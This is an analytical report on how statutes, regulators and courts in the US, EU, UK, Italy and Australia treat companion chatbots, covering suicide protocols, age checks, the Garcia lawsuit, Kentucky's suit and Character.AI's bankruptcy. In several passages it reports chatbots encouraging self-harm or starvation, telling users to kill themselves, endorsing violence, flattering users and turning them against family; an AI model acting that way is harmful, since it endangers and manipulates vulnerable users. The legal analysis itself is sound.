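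Inadequate age checks also put minors' privacy at risk. Character.AI has promised to keep under-18 accounts out of the sale, but the attorneys general argue that many minors' records are probably misclassified as adults' because the company did not check ages adequately from 2022 to 2025. Unless the company finds those accounts before the sale closes, the new owner will receive those children's conversations along with the adults'.

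## What statutes and regulators require of providers

Lawmakers have concentrated on suicidal users and children. New York and California already require companion apps to respond to signs of suicide, and in 2027 both states will begin to regulate in detail how a companion may talk to a minor. Regulators in Italy and Australia have acted mainly over children's access to sexual content. None of these laws specifies what a provider must do when an adult tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt someone else, as Jaswant Singh Chail did in 2021.

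### New York's law on suicide and self-harm

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Providers must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day go into a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025).

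New York law defines an AI companion fairly narrowly. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* lists three things the system must do: remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Replika presumably does all three, but a user-made pirate character on Character.AI might not meet the definition if it never asks about emotions. The law also excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the provider of a general assistant could argue that it is exempt. This is a weakness, because Grok, a general assistant, did slightly worse than Replika in the simulated conversations about suicide.

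New York's enacted law does not address threats to other people. An earlier bill for the same part of the state's code, which the New York State Assembly (2025) published in March, would have required a protocol for physical harm to others and let injured people sue. The enacted law has neither provision. However, the only response the earlier bill specified was referring the user to a crisis service, and it did not mention warning the person in danger.

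If Chail had sent his messages in New York today, the one on Christmas Eve saying he would die the next day might have triggered the protocol, but his plan to assassinate the Queen would not have. A provider could comply with the law by showing him a hotline number, even if it let the chatbot go on discussing the assassination.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, whatever its provider designed it for. It exempts customer service bots, some voice assistants, and video game characters that can discuss only the game. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to include some general assistants.

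Every provider must publish and follow a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the provider must make clear that it is not one. From July 2027 providers must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the app failed to detect most of them.

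When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexual content. The statutory text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), limits this second duty to visual material and statements that directly tell a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct, so explicit written roleplay can fall outside it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, as preventing sexually explicit material.

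Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to significant damage claims. The law does not define how to count violations, so if an app ignored 30 suicidal messages from one user, a court might award at least $1,000 or at least $30,000. The law does not itself give public prosecutors any power to enforce it.

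### California's SB 1119

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). One of them, SB 1119, contains all the requirements for chatbot risk assessments, audits, time limits and parental alerts. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that other bills deal with addictive social media features, social media companies' liability for injuries to children, and AI-generated material depicting child sexual exploitation. AB 2023, a separate chatbot bill with the same title as SB 1119, did not become law. The Senate shelved it on 30 August, according to LegiScan's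 *Companion chatbots* (2026).

Under SB 1119, a provider must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. A provider that bars minors, as Replika does, need only check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Apps will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age at account setup. The check may therefore still depend on an age typed in by the user or a parent. For browsers, Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed regulations reject self-declaration.

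Providers that admit children have much more to do from 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes these duties:

- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- Turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults.
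- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, praising excessively, or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.
- Take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to self-harm, or to cause physical or severe emotional harm to others.
- Pay for an independent child safety audit every two years, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market.

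In both companion apps and assistants, stored information about a user can make a model agree with them more, and the memory rule addresses this problem. For users aged 16 and 17, the law is more lenient about the stored conversations themselves, provided that the company does not use them to build a lasting profile.

The duty concerning harm to others would apply to messages like those the Texas family alleges their 17-year-old son received about his parents. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required chatbots to be incapable of encouraging violence, according to Mealey's *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025). SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures. Its crisis protocol covers only suicide and self-harm, so the bill has no specific requirement for responding to a child who announces a plan to hurt someone else.

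Under the final text, a provider that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. News reports have overstated this duty. Lecher writes that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and the California State Senate's press release, *A Victory for Children*, gives a similar impression.

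Many providers will probably choose the crisis line, since it works for children whose accounts are not linked to a parent's. It is also safer for a child in danger at home. But a parent who expects the law to guarantee a warning may not get one.

The rule on sexual content also leaves out some explicit writing. It prohibits "obscene matter", which California's Penal Code defines by a strict test that includes lacking any serious literary or artistic value. The separate ban on simulating romantic interest should cover most of the remaining explicit writing on a companion app, though perhaps not a scene between two fictional characters.

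Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit requirement until 2032. The makers of the apps most people think of as companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, almost certainly earn less than that, so the first audits will mostly cover large companies such as OpenAI, which supported the law.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A single negligent failure that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting on their behalf, can also sue over most of the chatbot's prohibited behaviour, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

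SB 1119's timetable appears to leave a six-month gap. The bill repeals SB 243's rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. In between, California will have no companion-specific rule requiring providers to give minors break reminders or keep sexual images from them. The suicide protocol for all users will still apply, as will general laws such as those on child sexual abuse material.

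### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, including general assistants (New York State Senate, 2026). It exempts tools for customer service or technical help if they cannot discuss anything else. It bars providers from offering minors twelve features, which fall into five rough groups.

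| Group | Features that providers may not offer to minors |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, or has human emotions; deceiving minors about its being a machine |
| Relationships | Claiming a personal, professional or authority relationship; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; any other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies in regulations |
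| Engagement | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about feelings; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before |
| Harmful content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; sexually explicit content |

The ban also applies to anyone whose age the provider has not confirmed, as Gioino (2026) notes in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*. A 40-year-old who refuses an age check would therefore lose access to a Replika husband entirely, not just to explicit roleplay. The law accepts a user's own declaration of age only if the user claims to be a minor. A provider must offer at least two methods of age assurance, including one that either avoids government documents or keeps the user anonymous to the provider.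 It must delete the data immediately afterwards unless another law requires keeping it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. S9051B gives injured users no right to sue, so families depend on the attorney general to act on their complaints.

New York's youth chatbot safety law comes close to banning minors from apps that sell relationships. Governor Hochul said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be friends, boyfriends or girlfriends (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law also seems to prohibit most fantasy roleplay for minors, since the chatbot usually plays a fictional human, such as a tavern captain.

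Violence towards others is not among the twelve features. If a 16-year-old wrote "My brother pays for it tonight" and a chatbot playing his bodyguard answered that it had never left his side, the reply would break the law because it implies a personal relationship. The reply's approval of an attack would matter only if the attorney general treated it as sycophancy. An assistant that discussed the same plan in a neutral, impersonal tone might not violate the law.

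The memory rule in S9051B could make some conversations more dangerous. It prohibits using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session and, unlike California's memory rule, makes no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries connect warning signs from separate conversations, such as a mention of suicide on Monday and a goodbye on Thursday. A New York provider could still respond to Thursday's message, but it would apparently have to ignore what the child had said on Monday.

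### Are New York's categories too vague?

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a child shows an assistant a poem and asks whether it is any good, the reply "I love the last line" is a personal opinion and could be flattery. If the child then writes that the poem is about her dead grandfather, asking how she is coping might be an unsolicited question about her emotions.

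California's law covers much of the same ground in more qualified terms.

| Subject | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context | Any flattery or sycophancy |
| Relationship | Romantic interest, or a claim to understand the child through a special bond | Any personal, professional or authority relationship |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for safety | No health or personal information from earlier sessions |
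| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | The attorney general |

The New York sponsors have mainly defended their law by stressing its strength. Assemblymember Alex Bores called it the country's strongest law protecting children from predatory algorithms, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media made a similar claim. Neither statement answers Gluck's point. A better defence is that the law lets the attorney general issue regulations to clarify the categories and does not let private lawyers bring a case over a compliment. Broad wording is also harder to design around. If a law banned only declarations of love, a provider could still have its chatbot tell a lonely child that she was its favourite person in the world.

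Consumer protection law has long relied on general words such as "deceptive", which courts have gradually made more precise. New York's providers, however, have only about two months between the law's signing and the date it takes effect to learn what "sycophancy" means, and each mistake could cost them $25,000. A cautious company may exclude minors or make its assistant too impersonal to comfort a child who needs it.

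Gluck's criticism is persuasive for opinions, praise and questions about feelings, but not very persuasive for the bans on sexually explicit content and on promoting self-harm, which are about as clear as such rules can be. The attorney general could fix much of the problem by publishing examples of permitted replies before bringing any cases. Allowing a chatbot to remember a suicide threat would be harder, because regulations may not be able to add an exception that the legislature left out.

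### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy, so the states have acted first. LaCasse counts 12 states that had passed a chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. Colorado's law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, these laws by passing its own. President Donald Trump has tried to discourage state regulation through an executive order, signed in December 2025, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that an executive order does not have the pre-emptive weight of an act of Congress. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI rules but not child safety laws. State protections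 for minors are therefore probably safer than rules for adults.

The First Amendment's protection of speech may be the greater risk. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with large amounts of sexual material. The decision helps states that want to keep sexually explicit roleplay from minors. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to treat violent material like sexual material.

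A state that banned violent roleplay for minors would therefore find the law hard to defend in court, which may partly explain why legislators have written so little about violence. New York's ban on opinions and flattery could also face a legal challenge, because it restricts what a chatbot may express on almost any subject. The *Brown* decision is much less of an obstacle to a rule about real plans, because requiring a provider to respond when a user seems to be planning a stabbing does not ban any story.

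### Italy's order and fine against Replika

Italy's data protection authority acted before any of these states, using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not mention chatbots but applies whenever a company processes the personal data of people in the EU. In the February 2023 order that preceded the removal of explicit roleplay, the authority found that Replika had no real age check and that Luka could not rely on a contract to justify processing minors' data, because minors cannot make one under Italian law.

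The authority suspended the order in June 2023 on several conditions, including clearer privacy information and an age barrier. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, by the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data. It also found that Luka had given users inadequate information and had not verified ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. The newer age check still had defects. Luka had 30 days to challenge the fine in court or settle by paying half, but it is unclear whether the company did either.

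Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the rules are about personal data. A provider could have a valid legal basis for processing that data, a clear privacy notice and a good age check, and still run a companion that tells an adult user to stab his brother.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. If a chatbot can produce pornography, material promoting self-harm or eating disorders, or very graphic violence, its provider generally has to establish that users are adults before giving them access to that material. The regulator, eSafety, can order a provider to comply, and a court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million for disobeying.

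The codes treat violence as content children should not see, but do not require a provider to act when a user describes violence they intend to commit. They give little further protection to adults who pass the age check, including those who are suicidal or dependent on the chatbot.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies less clearly to companion chatbots, because Parliament wrote it mainly for services where users encounter content from other users. Character.AI probably counts as such a service because its users publish characters, but Replika mostly falls outside the duties on such services because its companions are private. The Act separately requires providers that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks. This requirement excludes text-only material, so it covers explicit pictures from a companion but not explicit written roleplay. Australia's codes, by contrast, include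 explicit chat.

The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Illegal content includes encouragement of suicide and threats to kill. This would help close the gap for private companions like Replika, but it would not keep lawful explicit text from children.

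### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The EU's AI Act has the rule that comes closest to protecting vulnerable adults. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system seriously distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else, even if the company did not intend this effect. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

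A companion chatbot that drew a user with a long-term psychotic illness into a plan to attack someone could violate this ban. But an authority would have to show that the system exploited the illness and that this changed what the user did. Even with three psychiatrists, chat logs and a guilty plea, the evidence in Chail's case could not settle whether the chatbot had changed what he did.

The list of vulnerabilities is also limited. A man who has just lost his wife may be dangerously dependent on his companion without being old, disabled or poor. An authority might argue that bereavement is a specific social situation, but the Act's examples, such as extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, suggest something more lasting. The ban also requires no particular safeguards, so it is likely to matter mostly after someone has been hurt.

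### Which dangers the laws cover

The table compares the laws by the dangers they address. "Minors" in the New York S9051B row includes users whose age the provider has not confirmed.

| Law | Sexual content for minors | Sexual content for adults | Self-harm | Violence towards others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | No | No | Yes, all ages | No |
| California SB 243 | Images and direct urging only, until 2027 | No | Yes, all ages | No |
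| California SB 1119 | Obscene material and simulated romance | No | Yes, minors | Encouragement by the chatbot, minors only |
| New York S9051B | Yes | No, once age is confirmed | Yes, minors | No |
| GDPR, as Italy applied it | Indirectly, through age checks | No | No | No |
| Australia's codes | Yes, including text | Age check only | Yes, minors | Graphic material, minors only |
| UK Online Safety Act | Images, but not text alone | Illegal content only | Yes, mainly where users share content | Violent content for children and illegal threats, mainly where users share content |
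| EU AI Act | Only if it exploits a vulnerability and risks significant harm | Same test | Same test | Same test |

Of the dangers a user might reveal, threats to other people are the ones providers have the least legal duty to respond to. California will forbid chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt someone, and the EU's ban can apply when a vulnerable user harms another person. Neither rule specifically requires a provider to look for a user's violent plan, ask about it or warn anyone. When OpenAI refers threats to the police, it is following its own policy.

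Extending New York's 2025 protocol to threats, as the earlier Assembly bill proposed, would be a modest first step. The extended protocol could require the chatbot to stop playing its character and ask whether the danger is real. This would be easier to justify than requiring reports to the police, because many of those reports would be false alarms.

These laws focus on children but also protect vulnerable adults, almost entirely through provisions about suicide. Outside the EU, they do little for an adult whose companion chatbot reinforces a delusion or discourages her from seeing friends.

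The column on sexual content for adults is almost empty, and mostly should be, since adults may lawfully choose explicit roleplay. But none of these laws requires a provider to get an adult's consent before its chatbot makes sexual advances, or to make the chatbot stop if the adult refuses. A woman whose companion chatbot keeps propositioning her after she has told it to stop would mostly have to rely on general consumer law or sue the company herself.

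## Lawsuits and the duty of care owed to vulnerable users

People who sue companion app providers mostly have to rely on law much older than chatbots. The best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before a jury could decide whether Character.AI was to blame for a boy's death. Character.AI then went bankrupt, so even people with strong claims may recover little from it. The best-known lawsuits also concern children, which leaves open what a provider owes an adult who is lonely, ill or dependent on its chatbot.

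### How a claim works

Negligence is the most general claim. The plaintiff must prove that the provider owed the user a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Courts often find a duty where a company's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test for breach. A company should take a precaution if

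$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a yearly check of an app's crisis protocol costs $200,000 and removes a one-in-50 chance of a death that a court would value at $20 million. The expected loss is $400,000, so a provider that skipped the check would be negligent. These figures are invented, and juries usually ask more loosely what a reasonable company would have done.

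Three other claims concern the product or what the company told people about it. Megan Garcia, the mother of the boy who died, brought all four.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What Garcia alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct caused the harm | The company released the app to teenagers although it knew of the dangers |
| Defective product | The design was unreasonably dangerous | The app lacked proper age checks and exposed a child to sexual roleplay |
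| Failure to warn | A proper warning would probably have prevented the harm | Families did not learn how the app could affect a child |
| Deceptive marketing | The company misled consumers about something important | Characters passed themselves off as real people and licensed therapists |

### What *Garcia* decided

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 and had become attached to a Character.AI character based on *Game of Thrones* when he died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the character had a sexual and romantic relationship with him and, in their last exchange, urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that such apps have a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

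Garcia would probably have found causation the hardest part to prove. *The New York Times* published an earlier exchange in which the character objected when the boy mentioned killing himself, much as Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion sometimes discouraged him from dying. A jury would have had to separate the app's influence from everything else in the boy's life. But Garcia did not need to show that the app was the only cause, because a substantial contribution can be enough.

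On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Futurism reports that she allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, Google and the founders, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but the character's message "come home" is harder to classify because it is expression and also a result of how the company built and trained the system.

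The ruling settled no facts, because a judge deciding this kind of motion assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. It also left the free-speech question open. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that Conway was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage". She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the free-speech defence again later in the case.

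Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and did not publish the terms. So no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Families in other cases can cite the ruling, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

### The defences

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. According to AEI, a think tank, the company cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. Those decisions had good reason behind them, because if families could sue over a song or a novel, publishers would avoid dark subjects and everyone else would lose the work. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got the question wrong, and *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support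 of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, backed an immediate appeal.

Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her doubt seems too strong, because people write the training examples and character descriptions, and users read the output as stories or advice.

But treating the output as speech would not defeat every claim. A duty to check ages or run a crisis protocol wouldn't ban any story. The law also doesn't protect everything a person says to someone in danger. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. Carter knew what she was doing, so the comparison with a chatbot isn't exact. But cases about songs may be a poor guide too, because a song has the same words for every listener, while a companion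 chatbot responds to what one user has just told it.

Another defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content somebody else provided. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. The rejection makes sense because the law does not protect content a company helped to create, and the provider's own model writes the replies.

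User-made characters complicate the question of who is liable. Suppose another user publishes a cruel character, and it tells a suicidal user that nobody would miss him. The provider may have a good defence for hosting the character's description, but it has a much weaker one for the chatbot's reply and for recommending the character. A court could also hold the character's creator responsible, but the victim may never find out who that is.

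A provider can argue that the user's own act caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They have made exceptions, for example where a hospital was responsible for a patient, or where the risk of suicide was what made the defendant's conduct careless. The second exception fits a provider that neglects its crisis protocol.

This defence is more dangerous for adult plaintiffs. In most negligence cases in Florida, where Garcia sued, a person whom the jury finds more than 50% responsible for their own harm recovers nothing. A jury would probably assign less responsibility to a 14-year-old than to a 40-year-old who had the same conversation.

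### Kentucky's suit

A state can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released previously redacted parts of the complaint in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the new allegations, which concern conversations in 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and suggested that they starve themselves. Another allegedly gave a user who was thinking about self-harm a suggestion for making it more intense.

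The most legally important allegation may be that a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 about a chatbot that had mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. If this is accurate, the company had a specific warning from a user as well as the public criticism that followed Garcia's lawsuit. That would make it harder for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen such replies.

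The state chose these examples, so they don't show how common such replies were. The circumstances are also unclear. The complaint says some of the users were children but does not give ages for these examples. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. This may mean Character.AI's newer safeguards work, though one journalist's attempt is weak evidence.

Other states are suing over marketing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This approach avoids much of the argument about causation. It works less well against a company that promises little, so a provider could reduce its legal risk by changing its advertisements without changing its chatbot.

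### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*) and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). A court filing attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and regulators' attention (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*). Since the business was unsustainable even without its legal bills, the lawsuits probably hastened the collapse more than they caused it.

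Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale, and set nine conditions for a buyer. They later called for a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who would examine the transfer of users' data (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

The court did not let these objections delay the auction. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule them (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The company then drafted a model contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

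On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected again. The Illinois Attorney General says that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data, although the policy had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money. The coalition asked the court to reject the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and to require any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge accepted the bidder on condition that the company name its backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors.

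Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, worth more than $32 million with its other terms. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, excluding user data. If the first deal fails, Immersive Holdings can buy the app. The court has not yet approved either deal, and Character.AI expects to complete both around the end of December.

The attorneys general got part of what they wanted, because the deal excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. Adults' chats will still go to the buyer. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that this lets people keep their characters and chat histories. That benefits users who are attached to a companion, but it doesn't explain why users who would rather leave shouldn't have an enforceable right to have everything deleted before the transfer.

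### What a duty is worth when the provider cannot pay

Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a case that enforces its consumer protection law, but has to join the other creditors to collect any money. If no creditor has priority over the injured users, each gets roughly this share of what the company owes them:

$$\text{share paid} = \frac{\text{cash from sales} - \text{costs}}{\text{other debts} + \text{injury claims}}$$

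The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash. The other figures here are hypothetical. Suppose the bankruptcy costs $10 million and other debts total $55 million. Without injury claims, creditors would get about 63% of what they are owed. Adding $100 million of injury claims would cut that to about 22% for everyone, so a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1.1 million. Insurance could add to the money available.

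*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the court approves a sale on those terms, the buyer would be responsible for what it does with the app, but generally not for what happened before the sale.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a $200,000 check removed a one-in-50 chance of a $20 million loss. A provider with only $5 million to lose faces an expected liability of $100,000, so skipping the check would save it money.

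Garcia's decision to also sue Google therefore mattered a great deal, because Google can pay. For providers without a rich partner, lawmakers could require liability insurance. An insurer would have its own reason to test a provider's crisis protocol before selling it a policy. Some small providers might be unable to afford the premiums, which would be a loss to their users but also a sign that the apps' prices had not reflected their risks. Courts can also order a company to change how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, which can protect people even if the company has no money for damages.

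### What providers owe vulnerable adults

Suppose a 60-year-old widow talks to a companion chatbot every evening. She tells it that her sister thinks the relationship is unhealthy, and it answers that her sister doesn't understand her the way it does. Over the next year she stops seeing her sister. Child-safety laws and suicide protocols don't address this situation, because she is an adult and isn't suicidal.

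One view is that this is her own business, because adults are free to form attachments their families dislike, and a bereaved woman does not lose that freedom because a company classes her as vulnerable. Research gives this view some support. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) note that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use of companions, that users typically know they are not talking to a person, and that companions often complement human relationships.

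Giving vulnerable users special treatment puts their privacy at risk, because a provider can identify them only by analysing their most private messages. The Illinois Attorney General says the data in the Character.AI auction included risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged, so a buyer could acquire records that may have begun as a safety measure.

Supporters of a duty of care can accept most of this and still argue that a provider should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, as a carmaker or a gym should. The provider controls its chatbot, knows how it responds and earns money from it. Although the widow chose to use a companion, she didn't choose the training that may make it side with her against her sister. The duty also doesn't require a diagnosis, because the chatbot can respond to what she says. But negligence law usually compensates only recognised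 injuries, which don't include growing apart from a sister.

Fraser and colleagues divide current rules into three groups: "locks and blocks" (such as age checks and content filters), measures aimed at unhealthy relationships, and measures that hold providers accountable. They argue that good regulation needs all three, plus a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Their title uses the term "relational accountability" for this approach. They hold that vulnerability depends on a person's situation and on the relationship itself, so anyone can become vulnerable for a time.

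Fraser and colleagues' best argument is that providers have power over users, because they control the personality, memory, price and continued existence of something the user may love. Over many months, a companion chatbot can crowd out a person's other relationships even if no single reply is harmful. Judges and legislators have long imposed heavier duties on people who profit from others' reliance, such as trustees and employers. Fraser and colleagues also suggest gentler responses than blocking, such as changing the chatbot's tone or pace to reduce dependence.

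The proposal would give providers less certainty about their obligations. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that companies would press for exact rules, and say similar pressure in Britain turned a planned broad duty into a list of specific ones. Their proposal includes detailed guidance, but following it would not automatically protect a company. New York's ban on "flattery" shows that vague wording can lead cautious providers to restrict harmless conversation. A duty based on reasonableness carries less of this risk if liability depends on preventable harm rather than on individual compliments.

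A "best interests" duty is harder to accept because it could require a company to decide whether the widow's romance is good for her and, if not, to steer her away from it. A narrower duty would forbid the provider from using her attachment against her, for example by having the companion disparage her sister, beg her not to log off or offer a paid upgrade when she is upset. It would also require reasonable care once she shows signs of danger, but she could still spend every evening with the companion.

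The evidence for even this narrower duty is incomplete. Fraser and colleagues say that the known tragedies are rare relative to the number of users and do not establish that companions generally cause such outcomes. But with so many users, even rare problems affect many people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Under Hand's test, a precaution that imposes little burden can be worth taking even when the probability of harm is small, and stopping a companion from disparaging a user's family imposes little burden.

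### Whether a provider should have to warn a threatened person

A duty to users doesn't automatically protect the people they threaten. The usual model for protecting those people is a therapist's duty to protect anyone a patient seriously endangers. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the person or calling the police may be enough.

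A therapist hears a threat in person and usually knows the patient's name and history. The provider of a companion app may store far more of a user's words without any employee having read them, and may know the user only by a nickname. The analogy to a therapist therefore works best after staff have reviewed a conversation. But if the duty began only then, a company could avoid it by never reviewing conversations. Providers would also need a duty to look for serious threats, with more expected of a large company than of one with seven employees.

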